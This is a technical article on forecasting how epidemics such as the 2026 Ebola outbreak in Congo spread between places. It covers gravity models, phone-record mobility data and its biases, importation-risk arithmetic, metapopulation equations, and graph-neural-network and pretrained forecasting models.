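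The radiation model works well only in some settings. *Gravity vs radiation model* (2012) found it broadly accurate for commuting between cities but not within London. *Evaluating Spatial Interaction Models for Regional Mobility in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesolowski, O'Meara and colleagues, 2015) tested the gravity and radiation models against the phone records of 14.8 million subscribers in Kenya. The gravity model explained 79% of the variation in journeys between districts. The radiation model explained 1%, mainly because it missed the large flows between major towns. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the gravity model, since the researchers had fitted its parameters to the same records.

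Neither model did well in rural Kenya. Most people who left Garissa, a thinly populated district on the Somali border, went to Nairobi. The radiation model missed this, and the gravity model predicted far too much travel to the rest of the country. Both were unreliable for short trips in provinces that were home to 14 million people, nearly 40% of the population. Using road distance instead of straight-line distance improved predictions for travel between rural areas, but not overall. *Characterizing human mobility patterns in rural settings of sub-Saharan Africa* reports that gravity models fitted better in four countries when each type of trip, such as trips between more and less populated areas, had its own parameters, which again requires local travel data.

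Airline tables contain real passenger numbers. Epistorm took passenger flows between airports from the International Air Transport Association and the Official Airline Guide, and added daily commuting between neighbouring areas. Airline tables are suitable for forecasting whether a virus will reach another continent, but they omit road trips, such as a miner's motorcycle ride from Mongbwalu to Bunia.

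Phone apps can record much shorter journeys. SafeGraph, a US company, collected locations from about 47 million devices whose owners had agreed to share them with navigation, weather or social-media apps. App data requires a smartphone, whereas any phone with a SIM card generates call detail records. Each of these billing records contains a time, an anonymised subscriber number and the mast that handled the call, text or data session. Call detail records are the most useful source in a country like Congo, but also the hardest to obtain, because the operator has to agree and the records have to be processed securely.

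### Turning call records into a table of flows

In *Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics*, Chin, Johansson and colleagues (2025) used mobile phone data to measure travel in Bangladesh. They assigned each subscriber to one of 544 subdistricts each day, based on the mast the phone had used most. They counted a trip if the subdistrict had changed since the previous day, and a stay if it had not. For each route, they divided the number of trips by the number of subscribers who had started in the same place, then multiplied this share by the local population.

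In the invented example below, an operator has 80,000 subscribers in town A, which has 400,000 residents.

| | Stayed in A | Moved to B | Moved to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 79,396 | 600 | 4 |
| Share of subscribers | 99.245% | 0.75% | 0.005% |
| Estimated residents | 396,980 | 3,000 | 20 |

The estimate of 20 travellers to C comes from only four phones, so chance alone could make it 10 one day and 30 the next. Averaging over several weeks makes it steadier. Chin and colleagues also averaged the flows in the two directions, which made the estimated departures from each place equal the arrivals. That is reasonable for ordinary travel, but in Ituri it would hide families fleeing a district.

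Estimates of movement from phone records depend heavily on the rule used to decide where a subscriber was. A trader might leave home in A in the morning, call a customer from C at noon and phone her sister from home that night. *Census-derived migration data as a tool for informing malaria elimination policy* used data from Haiti that recorded the last mast of each day. *Data sharing and collaborations with Telco data during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Vodafone's records, used the masts to which phones connected between 22:00 and 05:00. Both rules would miss her trip. *Privacy guarantees for personal mobility data in humanitarian response* counted a trip in Afghanistan and Rwanda whenever a subscriber's next call or text came from a different district, which would give the trader two trips, one each way.

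A night-time rule is probably adequate for Ebola disease, which spreads through close contact such as nursing a patient. It would be a poor choice for measles, which a visitor can spread during a morning at the market. Counting every change of mast can record false trips, because the phone of someone who lives near a district boundary may switch between masts on either side while its owner stays at home. Vodafone's analysts largely avoided this by using large regions.

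For its first Ebola report, Flowminder counted subscribers as present in a health zone if their phones appeared there at least once. It had seen 11% of its study group in Lita, a zone near Bunia, after a week and 21.6% after a month. Subscribers stay in this count after they leave the zone, so it grows with the length of the study and a modeller can't use it as a daily flow. In July, Flowminder (2026) reported the average number of days subscribers spent in each zone, which is closer to the time they had to spread a virus there.

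Phones also leave no record on many days. In the Haitian data, the average subscriber made a call or sent a text on 59 days out of about 90. If a phone is recorded in A on Monday and not again until Thursday, in C, comparing each day with the one before will miss the trip unless the analyst fills in the gap. Operators make these choices differently. *Human mobility and COVID-19 initial dynamics* found that European operators supplied tables with the same layout but counted movements in different ways, so adding the tables together could give a meaningless total.

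### Calculating the risk of importation

With a table of flows, the forecaster can calculate how many infectious people to expect in each place:

infectious arrivals per day = (infectious residents of the origin / all residents of the origin) × daily travellers

If 200 of town A's 400,000 residents (one in 2,000) are infectious, the 3,000 daily travellers to B will include an average of 1.5 infectious people, and the 20 travellers to C will include 0.01. When several towns have infections, the forecaster does the same calculation for each and adds up the results.

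Over 30 days, C can expect 0.3 infectious arrivals. If arrivals are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. For B, the probability is already 78% on the first day, so B needs to prepare immediately. C's risk is also substantial, but someone looking only at a list of the busiest routes would miss it.

The 26% depends on several assumptions, and the table shows how much it changes when one of them is wrong.

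| Assumption | Expected infectious arrivals in C over 30 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people are infectious throughout and travel normally | 0.3 | 26% |
| Infectious people travel half as often as others | 0.15 | 14% |
| Infectious people go to C three times as often, because it has a hospital | 0.9 | 59% |
| The number of infectious people doubles every ten days | 1.0 | 64% |
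| The same 20 traders make the trip every day | 0.3 | 5% |

Growth has the largest effect. A risk calculated from today's infections is too low whenever the outbreak is expanding, so the forecaster needs to combine it with a growth forecast.

The row for the traders is based on each patient being infectious for eight days. About 25 people would then become infectious each day, and roughly 950 residents, or 0.24%, would be infectious at some point in the month. The chance that at least one of 20 particular traders would be infectious during the month is about 5%. But an infectious trader would visit C on several days in a row, so the average number of infectious arrivals is still 0.3. A table of daily trips does not show whether the travelers were 20 regular traders or 600 people who each traveled once.

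Chin and colleagues assumed in their simulations that people with symptoms do not travel and that infected people who are not yet infectious do. The second group matters greatly for Ebola disease, because patients become infectious only when symptoms begin and may feel well enough to travel until then. If all 200 infectious people stayed in A but another 200 were incubating the virus, C would still have a 26% chance of receiving an infected traveller. However, Kim and colleagues showed that Uganda's imported patients had crossed the border because they were ill. The adjustment therefore differs between destinations, and towns with good hospitals should move up the ranking.

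The length of the visit also matters. If a patient would infect an average of two people over eight infectious days, they would infect an average of 0.125 people during half a day in C and 1.75 during a week there. Most trips from Ituri and North Kivu to Uganda are short, according to the Oxford Martin School. Some travellers to C will be residents returning home. They are less likely to be infected than people who live in A, but if they are, they will fall ill in C.

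An infectious arrival may also infect nobody. In the simplest model, where patients recover at random times and spread the virus at a constant rate until then, the chance that one arrival fails to start a lasting outbreak is 1/R if R is above 1. With an R of 2, half of all introductions die out, so the chance of an outbreak in C from arrivals within 30 days is 14%, not 26%. Introductions die out even more often if a few patients cause most of the infections.

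Uganda shows how large this difference can be. SSHAP (2026), a platform for social scientists who advise on humanitarian emergencies, counted 20 Ugandan cases by the time the last patient left hospital on 16 July. Fifteen had come from Congo, so only five people apparently caught the virus in Uganda, or one local infection for every four cases. A forecast that the virus would reach Uganda would have been right, but one that also assumed an R of 2 there would have predicted far too many cases.

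### People and places the data miss

Phone records omit people without phones, who may travel differently. *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare* reports a 2023 survey of 159 people, of whom 26% owned a phone. About half of all reported visits were to places with widely available reception. Owners and non-owners visited such places about equally often, so phone records would have captured roughly 18% of the visits. Owners made more journeys per person than non-owners, so scaling up from their records would overestimate travel.

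Women in Bangladesh were 32% less likely than men to own a phone, according to *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread*. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* describes further distortions in phone data, for example when families share a phone or when people switch theirs off because they have run out of credit or power. Young children are likely to be the most important travellers for measles, but they rarely have phones. In a Zambian travel survey cited by *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling*, carers of small children in one area took an average of 0.48 children along on overnight trips.

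These biases do not always spoil a forecast. In Haiti, travel patterns in the phone data closely matched those in a large household survey. According to the influenza study of Bangladesh, if phone data exaggerate travel equally everywhere, a simulated epidemic spreads too quickly but reaches places in the right order. As with uneven surveillance, the order changes only if the bias differs between routes, which seems likely where one road leads to a city and another to villages where few people own phones.

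Relying on a single operator can cause this kind of difference. Chin and colleagues obtained records from three operators in Bangladesh, with about 100 million subscriptions in total. One operator's data showed travel between 93% of pairs of subdistricts, another's between 78%, and the third's between only 10%. The third operator's subscribers moved more often, with 14% leaving their district on an average day, compared with 3% of the first operator's.

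The researchers then simulated the same epidemic with each dataset. When R0 was 1.3 or higher, the virus reached almost all of the 64 districts within 30 days in simulations that used the third operator's data. With location data from Meta's smartphone apps, it reached between four and eight districts if the outbreak began in Dhaka. The final size of the epidemic was similar in every case, so checking only the national total would not have revealed the problem. For outbreaks that began in the two big cities, a gravity model with parameters from earlier studies came closer to the combined data than Meta's records did. Real movement data that cover too few people can therefore be worse than a formula.

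Flowminder left 63 health zones out of its first Ebola report, three of them in Ituri (Jiba, Linga and Mangala). The report's maps showed the excluded zones in the same grey as zones that no subscriber had visited, though the July report used different shades for the two groups. A model that treated grey as zero travel would have estimated no risk of importation to Mangala, yet laboratories confirmed 92 cases there in three weeks of August. Missing flows need their own code in the data, and an estimate based on travel time or a gravity model is a better substitute than zero.

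### Checking SafeGraph against voters

Researchers can rarely check app data, because nobody knows how many people visited a shop or a park. Polling places are an exception, because officials record who voted. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared SafeGraph's counts with official turnout at 558 polling places in North Carolina on election day in 2018. They subtracted the average number of devices on the days before and after to remove people who were there for other reasons.

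The rank correlation between devices and voters was 0.383, where 1 would mean that both ranked the polling places in the same order. Polling places where SafeGraph recorded 20 extra devices had between about 300 and 2,300 voters. SafeGraph captured a smaller share of voters at polling places where more voters were over 65 or non-white. The researchers repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays and found that differences between the buildings were unlikely to explain the smaller share.

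They also calculated what would happen if officials distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts. Polling places with older and less white electorates had 21% of the voters but would receive 13% of the masks, 37% less than their share. Those with younger and whiter electorates would receive 33% more than their share. The test covers one state on one day, and it concerns places rather than individual people. Even so, it shows that a sample of 47 million devices can be biased, and the people it missed were at higher risk from COVID-19.

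Data providers usually do not disclose which apps supply their locations, so a forecaster may not know when the group of users changes. If a provider adds a popular app and the number of devices rises by 20%, recorded trips will also rise by about 20% even if nobody travels more. Dividing trips by the number of active devices removes most of this error, but not if the new users travel more than everyone else, as a group of students might. Flowminder avoided this error by following the same subscribers throughout, but such a group leaves out anyone who arrives later, including newly displaced families.

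### Borders and small flows

A national operator's phone records usually end at the border, where phones connect to a foreign network or their owners buy a local SIM card. Modellers then depend on staff counts at crossing points. IMPACT Initiatives warns in *2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that the counts on the border with South Sudan cover only daytime traffic at monitored points. For Uganda, it lists 2,603 arrivals over ten days in May in the three main destination districts, or 260 a day. McCabe and colleagues used a count of 1,871 a day from Ituri alone. The two figures presumably cover different crossing points or types of traveller, but a modeller who chose one without checking could be wrong by a factor of seven.

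Privacy rules remove or blur the smallest flows. Meta deletes any flow of fewer than ten users in an eight-hour window, and the Congolese flows mapped by IMPACT Initiatives include only routes with more than 50 journeys a month. A route with one traveller a day would not appear in either dataset. At town A's infection rate, the chance that such a route brings an infectious visitor to its destination within 30 days is only 1.5%. But if A has 100 such routes, the chance that at least one destination receives an infectious visitor is 78%. Deleting all of these routes would hide a probable event, although nobody could say which place it would affect.

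Differential privacy causes a similar problem. If each subscriber can change a day's count by at most one, an epsilon of 0.5 again gives an average error of two. This error hardly matters for the 600 phones on the route to B, but on the route to C it is two phones out of four, or ten travellers out of an estimated 20. Publishing weekly totals can help if the operator adds noise only once to each total. However, a subscriber who travels every day contributes several trips to a weekly total, so the operator must either add more noise or limit how many trips each person contributes.

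### Correcting phone data with surveys

Surveys can show how people without phones travel. Suppose 100,000 residents of a town have phones and 2% of them leave each day, while only 0.5% of the other 300,000 do. Applying the phone owners' rate to all 400,000 residents gives 8,000 travellers a day, whereas calculating the two groups separately gives 2,000 plus 1,500, or 3,500. Flowminder's monthly estimates for Congo use survey data to adjust for phone ownership and the operator's market share. Its first Ebola report, published 13 days after the declaration, did not include these adjustments.

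Many corrections use less information than this example. An analyst who knows only that the phone data contain too few women may give each woman in the data more weight. This works if women with phones travel like women without them, which is doubtful if phone owners are richer or live in town. *The use of mobile phone data to inform analysis of COVID-19* says that it remains unclear how well phone data represent people without phones in different settings.

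A survey is also too small to correct individual routes. The one with 159 participants recorded 536 destinations, while a table for Congo has more than a quarter of a million cells. Such a survey can improve the estimate of how much people travel overall, and perhaps how far, but not the estimate of the flow from Mongbwalu to a single zone. Weighting also cannot restore a route on which the operator recorded nobody. If the survey was done before the outbreak, it may not reflect how people travel during it.

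### When travel changes or the data stop

Uganda closed its border with Congo on 27 May, but crossings may have continued. IMPACT Initiatives reports that in past outbreaks such closures pushed people onto unmonitored routes. Trade and work also continued during the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak in the same region, because people still needed the income. As late as September, SSHAP was calling for research on the effects of the closure, especially on the Congolese side. Without a measurement of the remaining flow, it makes sense to run the forecast with several values, such as 10%, 50% and 100% of the earlier flow.

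The important origins can also change. Flowminder first followed people from three zones in Ituri. By the end of June, cases were rising in Beni, Butembo and Katwa in North Kivu, and travel from Ituri did not seem to explain all of the spread there. Flowminder therefore added a second group of subscribers, from those three North Kivu zones. It called this an interim solution while it looked for money to measure travel between all the high-risk zones. With a full table of flows, forecasters could have changed the origins on their own as new cases appeared.

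Phone data are available sooner than census data, but not immediately. Flowminder's report of 17 July covered journeys up to 8 June, more than five weeks earlier. Older data can still be useful if the main routes stay the same. In Bangladesh, the shares of people travelling on each route in 2017 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.73, which Chin and colleagues considered high enough to treat the 2020 data as typical, although a correlation of that size leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. They also removed six days around the Eid holidays because travel was unusual, but those are the days a forecaster most needs when the forecast period includes a holiday.

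Finally, a company can stop supplying its data. SafeGraph gave researchers free access early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and CDC, several US cities and many academics used its data. According to Lyu and colleagues, the mobility series has had no updates since 2022. A model trained on those data can't simply run without them, and reusing the last available values would mean assuming that people still travel as they did during the pandemic.

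One precaution is to let the model learn how much weight to give movement data, as *MiCA* (Guo, Deng and Shen, 2026) does, although it still needs the data in some form. A more dependable precaution is to train a second version from the start on travel times or estimates from a gravity model. Comparing the two versions on past outbreaks also shows how much accuracy the phone data add, which is useful to know before paying for them.

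## Building the forecasting model

A metapopulation model simulates a separate epidemic in each place and connects the epidemics through travellers. It is the most direct way to combine counts of infections, residents and journeys, and several newer machine-learning models contain one.

### Equations for connected towns

The simplest version divides the P_n residents of place n into three groups: S_n who are still susceptible, I_n who are infectious, and R_n who have recovered or died. F_mn is the number of residents of place m who spend the day in place n, and F_nn is the number of people who stay at home in n. Two equations give the new infections:

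infectious people present in n: J_n = sum over all places m of F_mn × I_m / P_m

new infections per day in n: N_n = β_n × J_n × S_n / P_n

Three more update the groups each day:

change in S_n = −N_n

change in I_n = N_n − γ × I_n

change in R_n = γ × I_n

β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average and R0 is β/γ.

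Case data, corrected for missed infections, supply I, the movement table supplies F, and the population map supplies P. The model uses P to calculate both the share of travellers who are infectious and the share of people at the destination who can still catch the virus.

Town A from the previous section has 400,000 residents, 200 of them infectious, and sends 3,000 travellers a day to B and 20 to C. If β is 0.25 and γ is 0.125, each infection lasts eight days and R0 is 2. The equations then give averages of about 50 new infections a day in A, 0.375 in B and 0.0025 in C. A simulation that draws whole numbers at random would have no new infections in B on about 69% of days. Once somebody in B is infected, B's own travellers can carry the virus to other towns, so the model needs no extra equation for indirect routes.

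The modeller fits the model by looking for values of β and γ that reproduce the reported cases. A single β for the whole country is usually too rigid, because people in one zone may isolate patients sooner than people in another. But a separate β for each of the 519 Congolese health zones on each day would give the model as many unknowns as there are case counts. The model could then match any set of case counts perfectly and would be useless for forecasting.

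### A graph neural network by hand

A graph neural network learns from past data how cases in one place affect later cases in another. Each place is a node, and each link between two places is an edge. Every node has a list of features, such as its case counts in recent weeks, its population and its rainfall. In a message-passing step, each place combines its own features with those of the places linked to it:

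H_new = σ(D⁻¹ L H W)

H is a table with a row for each place and a column for each feature. L records the links between places, including one from each place to itself. D⁻¹ divides each row of L by its total, so that multiplying by H averages the features of linked places. W contains weights that the network learns in training. σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *EpiGNN* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a step of this form to forecast influenza and COVID-19.

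Suppose that A, B and C lie along one road, so that A borders B and B borders C, and that they reported 40, 10 and 0 cases last week. With one feature and a weight of 1, the step is just averaging:

| Town | Cases last week | After one step | After two steps | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | (40 + 10) / 2 = 25 | 20.8 | 16.3 |
| B | 10 | (40 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 16.7 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
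| C | 0 | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 | 10.8 | 15.1 |

After one step, town C's number reflects the cases in town B, and after two it also reflects those in town A. After five, the towns' numbers are almost indistinguishable, which researchers call oversmoothing. Xie and colleagues tested one to five steps on US influenza data and found that accuracy fell as they added steps.

The last layer turns these numbers into a forecast. If training gives a weight of 0.9 to a town's own cases and 0.2 to the average after one step, the forecasts for next week are 41, 12.3 and 1. A model that only multiplied each town's own count by a growth factor would predict zero for C every week.

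The network can use population only if the modeller includes it as a feature or converts case counts into per-capita rates. Otherwise, 40 cases in a village of 4,000 people are the same input as 40 cases in a city of 400,000.

### Adding time, a loss and uncertainty

One week's count cannot show whether cases are rising, so the network also needs a temporal layer. A recurrent layer reads the counts from oldest to newest and updates a list of numbers, h, that acts as its memory. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Hybridization*, give the update for an older network called ColaGNN:

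h_t = tanh(w × x_t + U × h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the count at time t, the network learns w, U and b, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. EpiGNN instead slides short filters along the last 20 counts. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 measures the change from the first week to the third, so it turns counts of 10, 20 and 40 cases into 30.

Training then needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the forecasts are, usually the mean squared error. If the towns actually report 50, 14 and 0 cases, the squared errors are 81, 2.9 and 1. Town A accounts for 95% of the total, so training will mostly improve the forecast for A. If the modeller adds one to each count, takes logarithms and squares the differences, town C accounts for 90% of the total. Squared errors in raw counts therefore suit forecasting demand for hospital beds in a city, while logarithms are more suitable when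 the first few cases in a small town matter.

The network can express uncertainty by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each place and drawing possible outcomes from that distribution. Sotomayor Valenzuela, Cramb and Wraith (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Stochastic Graph-Based Learning for Infectious Disease Forecasting*, did this for weekly COVID-19 cases in 3,218 US counties, linking counties that share a border. They ran each model 100 times. They trained on data up to 11 December 2021 and tested on the next 297 days, which included the large Omicron wave.

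The model's forecasts followed the overall course of the epidemic but were one step late. That is a serious weakness, because the last-value baseline is also one step late and requires no training. Repeating the runs shows only how much the forecasts vary from run to run and does not account for errors in the case data.

### Which places to link

Border links give all neighbours equal weight. To use measured flows instead, the modeller replaces the ones in L with the number of travellers and puts the number of people who stay at home on the diagonal. Without the people who stay at home, dividing each row by its total would make a town with 20 visitors look as exposed as one with 20,000.

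The network can also learn links from the case data. EpiGNN compresses each region's recent counts into a list of numbers and compares the lists for every pair of regions to get a score in each direction. It subtracts one score from the other and replaces negative results with zero, so each learned link runs only one way. It then adds the border links, with weights it also learns, and any available travel flows.

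Xie and colleagues tested EpiGNN on three influenza datasets and two COVID-19 datasets. Its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 5.6% lower than the best competing model's for influenza and 13.4% lower for COVID-19. For Spain, adding movement data from Facebook reduced the error of forecasts seven days ahead by 11%, from 162.5 cases to 145.3, but the gain was only about 4% at three and 14 days. The Spanish dataset covered 35 regions for 122 days, and the test used roughly the last 37, so this result comes from one part of a single wave.

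The Australian results show that complex models can be less accurate than simple ones. Three days ahead, plain autoregression had an error of 85 cases, while the best neural network other than EpiGNN had an error of 128. EpiGNN had a lower error of 71, probably in part because it adds an autoregression to its own output for COVID-19.

Kong and colleagues later ran EpiGNN on the same Australian counts and got an error of 388 when forecasting only two days ahead, compared with 180 for ColaGNN. EpiGNN was better from eight to 17 days ahead, and ColaGNN from 20 days on. The optional autoregression or some other setting may explain the difference from the original results. A published ranking of two such networks may not hold when another team reruns them.

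MiCA, the model from Guo and colleagues that learns how much weight to give movement data, instead infers links from one series per region that records how much people there move about. It tests whether changes in one region's series help predict later changes in another's, after allowing for the other series. A link doesn't necessarily mean that people travel between the two regions. It could appear because two states introduced lockdowns a week apart. With 49 states there are 2,352 possible one-way links, and a 5% significance threshold without further correction would produce about 118 links by chance at each time lag. MiCA therefore learns a second set of weights that can reduce the influence of individual links. A separate weight controls how much the links count overall. It starts small, so the model relies on the links more only if that improves its forecasts.

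Guo and colleagues added MiCA to two small forecasting models and tested them on COVID-19 cases, COVID-19 deaths and influenza in the United States and on dengue in Brazil. MiCA reduced RMSE by an average of 9% for DLinear, a linear model with about 400 parameters, but by only 2.2% for the stronger model, a simplified version of PatchTST. When the researchers replaced the inferred links between places with links from each place only to itself, the error rose by 6.1% for DLinear and 0.5% for the stronger model. Most of the stronger model's gain therefore probably came from the extra trainable layer rather than the movement data.

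In the same tests, three graph neural networks had errors 8% to 15% larger than those of plain autoregression on US COVID-19 cases. Guo and colleagues argue that there is too little clean data for such networks to learn which of the many possible connections between places to use.

STOEP, the model in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts with measured flows between regions. It strengthens or weakens these links by comparing each region's recent case curve with nine typical patterns it has learned. It then feeds the adjusted links and the recent data into a graph neural network, which estimates β and γ for each region and day. Metapopulation equations turn those values into a forecast of cases.

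Researchers tested STOEP on COVID-19 in Japan's 47 prefectures and influenza in 11 cities in Zhejiang, China. Its RMSE was 10.3% lower for COVID-19 and 11.8% lower for influenza than that of MepoGNN, an earlier model of the same type. Adjusting the links reduced the influenza error by 8.3%. The component that estimates lasting relationships between regions reduced the error by 7.3% for influenza and 5.6% for COVID-19. Each test covered only the last eighth of the data, which for Japan meant about two months of the Delta wave in 2021. Zhejiang's provincial disease-control centre now uses STOEP for daily influenza forecasts.

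| | EpiGNN | MiCA | STOEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of links | Borders, similar case curves and, optionally, flows | Related changes in each region's mobility | Flows, adjusted using case curves |
| Use of population | None | None | In the epidemic equations |
| Reduction in RMSE | 5.6% (influenza), 13.4% (COVID-19) | 5.6% on average | 10.3% (COVID-19), 11.8% (influenza) |
| Compared with | Best competing model | The same model without MiCA | MepoGNN |

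The percentages do not rank the three models, because each team used different data and a different point of comparison.

### When epidemic equations help and when they hurt

Instead of placing a neural network inside the equations, as STOEP does, a modeller can let the network forecast freely and penalise it for breaking them. Researchers often call such networks physics-informed. For a single place, the loss becomes:

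loss = (forecast error)² + λ × [predicted change in I − (β × I × S / P − γ × I)]²

Suppose a town has 100 infectious people and almost everyone else is susceptible. Population enters the equation through S / P, which is close to 1 here. With β at 0.25 and γ at 0.125, the equation gives about 12.5 more infectious people tomorrow. If the network predicts 30 more, it differs from the equation by about 17.5 people, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. The model is an ordinary neural network when λ is zero and can do little except reproduce the equation when λ is very large.

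The penalty is most useful when data are scarce, because it rules out curves that no epidemic could follow. It makes the forecast worse when the equation leaves out something important. For example, if a new laboratory triples the number of reported cases in a week, the equation can fit the rise only with a higher β, and the forecast will then predict growth that isn't real.

STAN, a 2021 network with a penalty of this kind, may be an example. In Ruan and colleagues' comparison, its average error on the Zhejiang influenza data was 150 cases, no better than the 149 of the basic SIR equations alone. A graph neural network without epidemic equations had an error of 79, and MPSTAN, a hybrid whose equations include travel between places, had an error of 83. These networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the equations caused STAN's larger error. On the Japanese data,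 STAN's error of 348 was far lower than the SIR equations' 617, but still higher than that of the network without equations.

STOEP's published equations also omit the factor S_n / P_n, so new infections do not slow down as people become immune unless the network lowers β. This would hardly matter for Ebola disease in Congo, where nearly everyone is susceptible, but it could matter for influenza.

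STOEP's filter for noisy estimates would be a bigger problem in Congo. On the advice of epidemiologists, Ruan and colleagues halve β in regions that have had almost no infections in the past two weeks. Zones the virus has not yet reached always meet that condition, so their predicted first cases are halved too, unless the network learns to compensate. The filter would not change the ranking of these zones, but it would make their risk look too low. Removing it raised the error in influenza forecasts by only 1.4%, so a model that forecasts the virus's arrival in new zones would lose little accuracy without it.

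Another type of hybrid uses machine learning to correct a finished mechanistic forecast. Rodríguez and colleagues describe one that learned the usual errors of an influenza model in each US state, and its developers won the CDC's 2018/19 forecasting challenge with a later version. This works if the mechanistic model makes similar errors every season, but a new outbreak has no earlier seasons to learn them from.

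### Simpler learners

Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by those before it. It trains on a table with one row for each place and week. A row for Beni might contain its cases in the last three weeks, its population, the travel time to the nearest affected zone, and the expected number of infectious arrivals calculated from phone records. Location enters the model only through columns that the modeller has calculated. The modeller can easily test what the movement data contribute by deleting the arrivals column and training again.

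Decision trees extrapolate badly. Their predictions are combinations of outcomes in the training data, so if no zone has reported more than 50 cases in a week, the model is unlikely to predict 200. Predicting the ratio of next week's cases to this week's avoids most of the problem, although the modeller then has to decide how to handle weeks with no cases.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are simpler still. They usually predict the next change in a series from its recent changes and the model's recent errors. Each place has its own model, which doesn't use the map or the population unless the modeller adds them as extra inputs. Vector autoregression connects places by letting each count depend on earlier counts everywhere. For 519 health zones, it would need 269,361 coefficients to look back just one week. *EpiCastBench* omits it because long runs of zeros make its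 estimates unstable. Such runs are common in maps of a new disease. In the benchmark's weekly Zika counts from Mexico, 75% of the entries are zero.

### Models pretrained on other data

A pretrained model can forecast a new outbreak without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Alternatively, the modeller can first fine-tune it by training it briefly on local data.

Some of these models are trained on real time series. One is LPTM, a model with 114 million parameters described in *AI for Epidemiology* (Prakash, 2026). Its training data came from finance, retail and other fields, as well as from Project Tycho, an archive of past epidemics. According to Prakash, LPTM needs about two thirds as much data as its competitors to match the best results. This reduction is useful for a disease with three years of records but would help little when only three weeks of data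 exist.

Other models learn from simulated epidemics, whose number is limited only by computing time. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) generated millions of epidemics from 12 kinds of population group and more than 20 ways of moving between them. Its model, CAPE, made better zero-shot forecasts than general time-series models. Mantis trained entirely on the simulated data in *Reservoir*, and public health agencies in several countries now use it. *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading* (2025) trains a network on simulated outbreaks, then on a small dataset from the new setting, to predict whether a handful of infections will grow into an outbreak or die out by chance.

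None of these models can learn about anything its simulations leave out, such as a laboratory that tests for the wrong virus.

Many pretrained models handle location poorly. A model that takes a single case series as input has no map, so its forecast for an unaffected zone is based only on a row of zeros. The modeller can add neighbours' cases or expected infectious arrivals as extra inputs if the model accepts them, or describe each place with numbers such as those from Google's population model. The modeller can add population in the same way, or use counts per resident.

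Marking known events in a model's input can also improve its forecasts. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) reports an experiment with Thai disease records from 1980 to 2021, a period with several changes in government policy. A pretrained model made better forecasts when the researchers marked the date of a policy change in its input. The improvement was largest when the forecast period crossed that date. During an outbreak, someone would have to decide which events to mark before knowing their effects.

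Choosing among pretrained models is also difficult. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) compares 17 neural and pretrained models on US influenza, one to four weeks ahead. The researchers separately tested forecasts for later dates and forecasts across regions. The test across regions is closer to forecasting for a newly affected health zone, which has no history of its own. For doctor visits, the researchers' own combination of several models was the most accurate.

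### Forecasters built on language models

*Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes PandemicLLM, a large language model adapted to use text, which numerical models cannot take as input. Its prompt can include public health policies and information about virus variants. A recurrent layer converts recent hospital admissions into numbers that the language model can process alongside the words. The developers fine-tuned the model to predict the trend in hospital admissions for each US state, one week and three weeks ahead.

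The language model predicts a category on an ordered scale from falling to rising, not a number of patients. A hospital can use this to decide whether to prepare for more admissions, but it needs another model to estimate how many beds to add. Population and location can be included as sentences in the prompt, such as how many people live in the state. This is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the numbers correctly. If the number of travellers halves, the metapopulation equations halve the expected arrivals, but a language model may not.

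Language models can choose among numerical models, as well as make forecasts and write the code for them. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses evidence about an outbreak and selects from a pool of forecasting models, because no single pretrained model was best in every setting. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, the system's risk estimate rose before the official alert, while estimates from other methods stayed near their earlier levels. A single outbreak does not show how often the system would raise false alarms.

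### Matching the model to the data

With eight observations, a modeller can estimate little more than a growth rate. Suppose infections double every ten days and each count is typically off by about 30%. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of eight daily counts gives a 95% range for the growth rate from halving every 16 days to doubling every four. Eight weekly counts with the same errors narrow the range to doubling every eight to 13 days, because they cover a longer period.

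The eight counts are too few for any of the three graph-based models. EpiGNN needs 20 past counts to make one forecast, STOEP uses 14 days of data to predict the next 14, and MiCA in its published tests needed at least 14 steps for one training example. A metapopulation model with a single β for all places is the better choice. The duration of infection can come from earlier outbreaks and the movement table from phone records or a gravity model, which leaves only β and the initial number of infections to estimate from the eight counts.

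A hundred weeks of data allow more, but not as much as one might expect. If a model reads 24 weeks and predicts the next 12, as in *EpiCastBench*, a hundred weeks contain 65 training examples for each place before the modeller sets any aside for testing. These examples overlap heavily, and all of them may come from two or three waves. Data from 50 places also provide less than 50 times as much information as data from one, because infections in neighbouring places tend to rise and fall together.

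A modeller can sensibly start with autoregression that uses the same weights for every place, then try gradient boosting with a few columns for population and travel. A small graph neural network with one message-passing step is worth trying next, but the modeller should keep it only if it beats the simpler models on later dates. On 127 days of COVID-19 counts from Colombia, some of the deep networks in *EpiCastBench* did far worse than repeating the last value.

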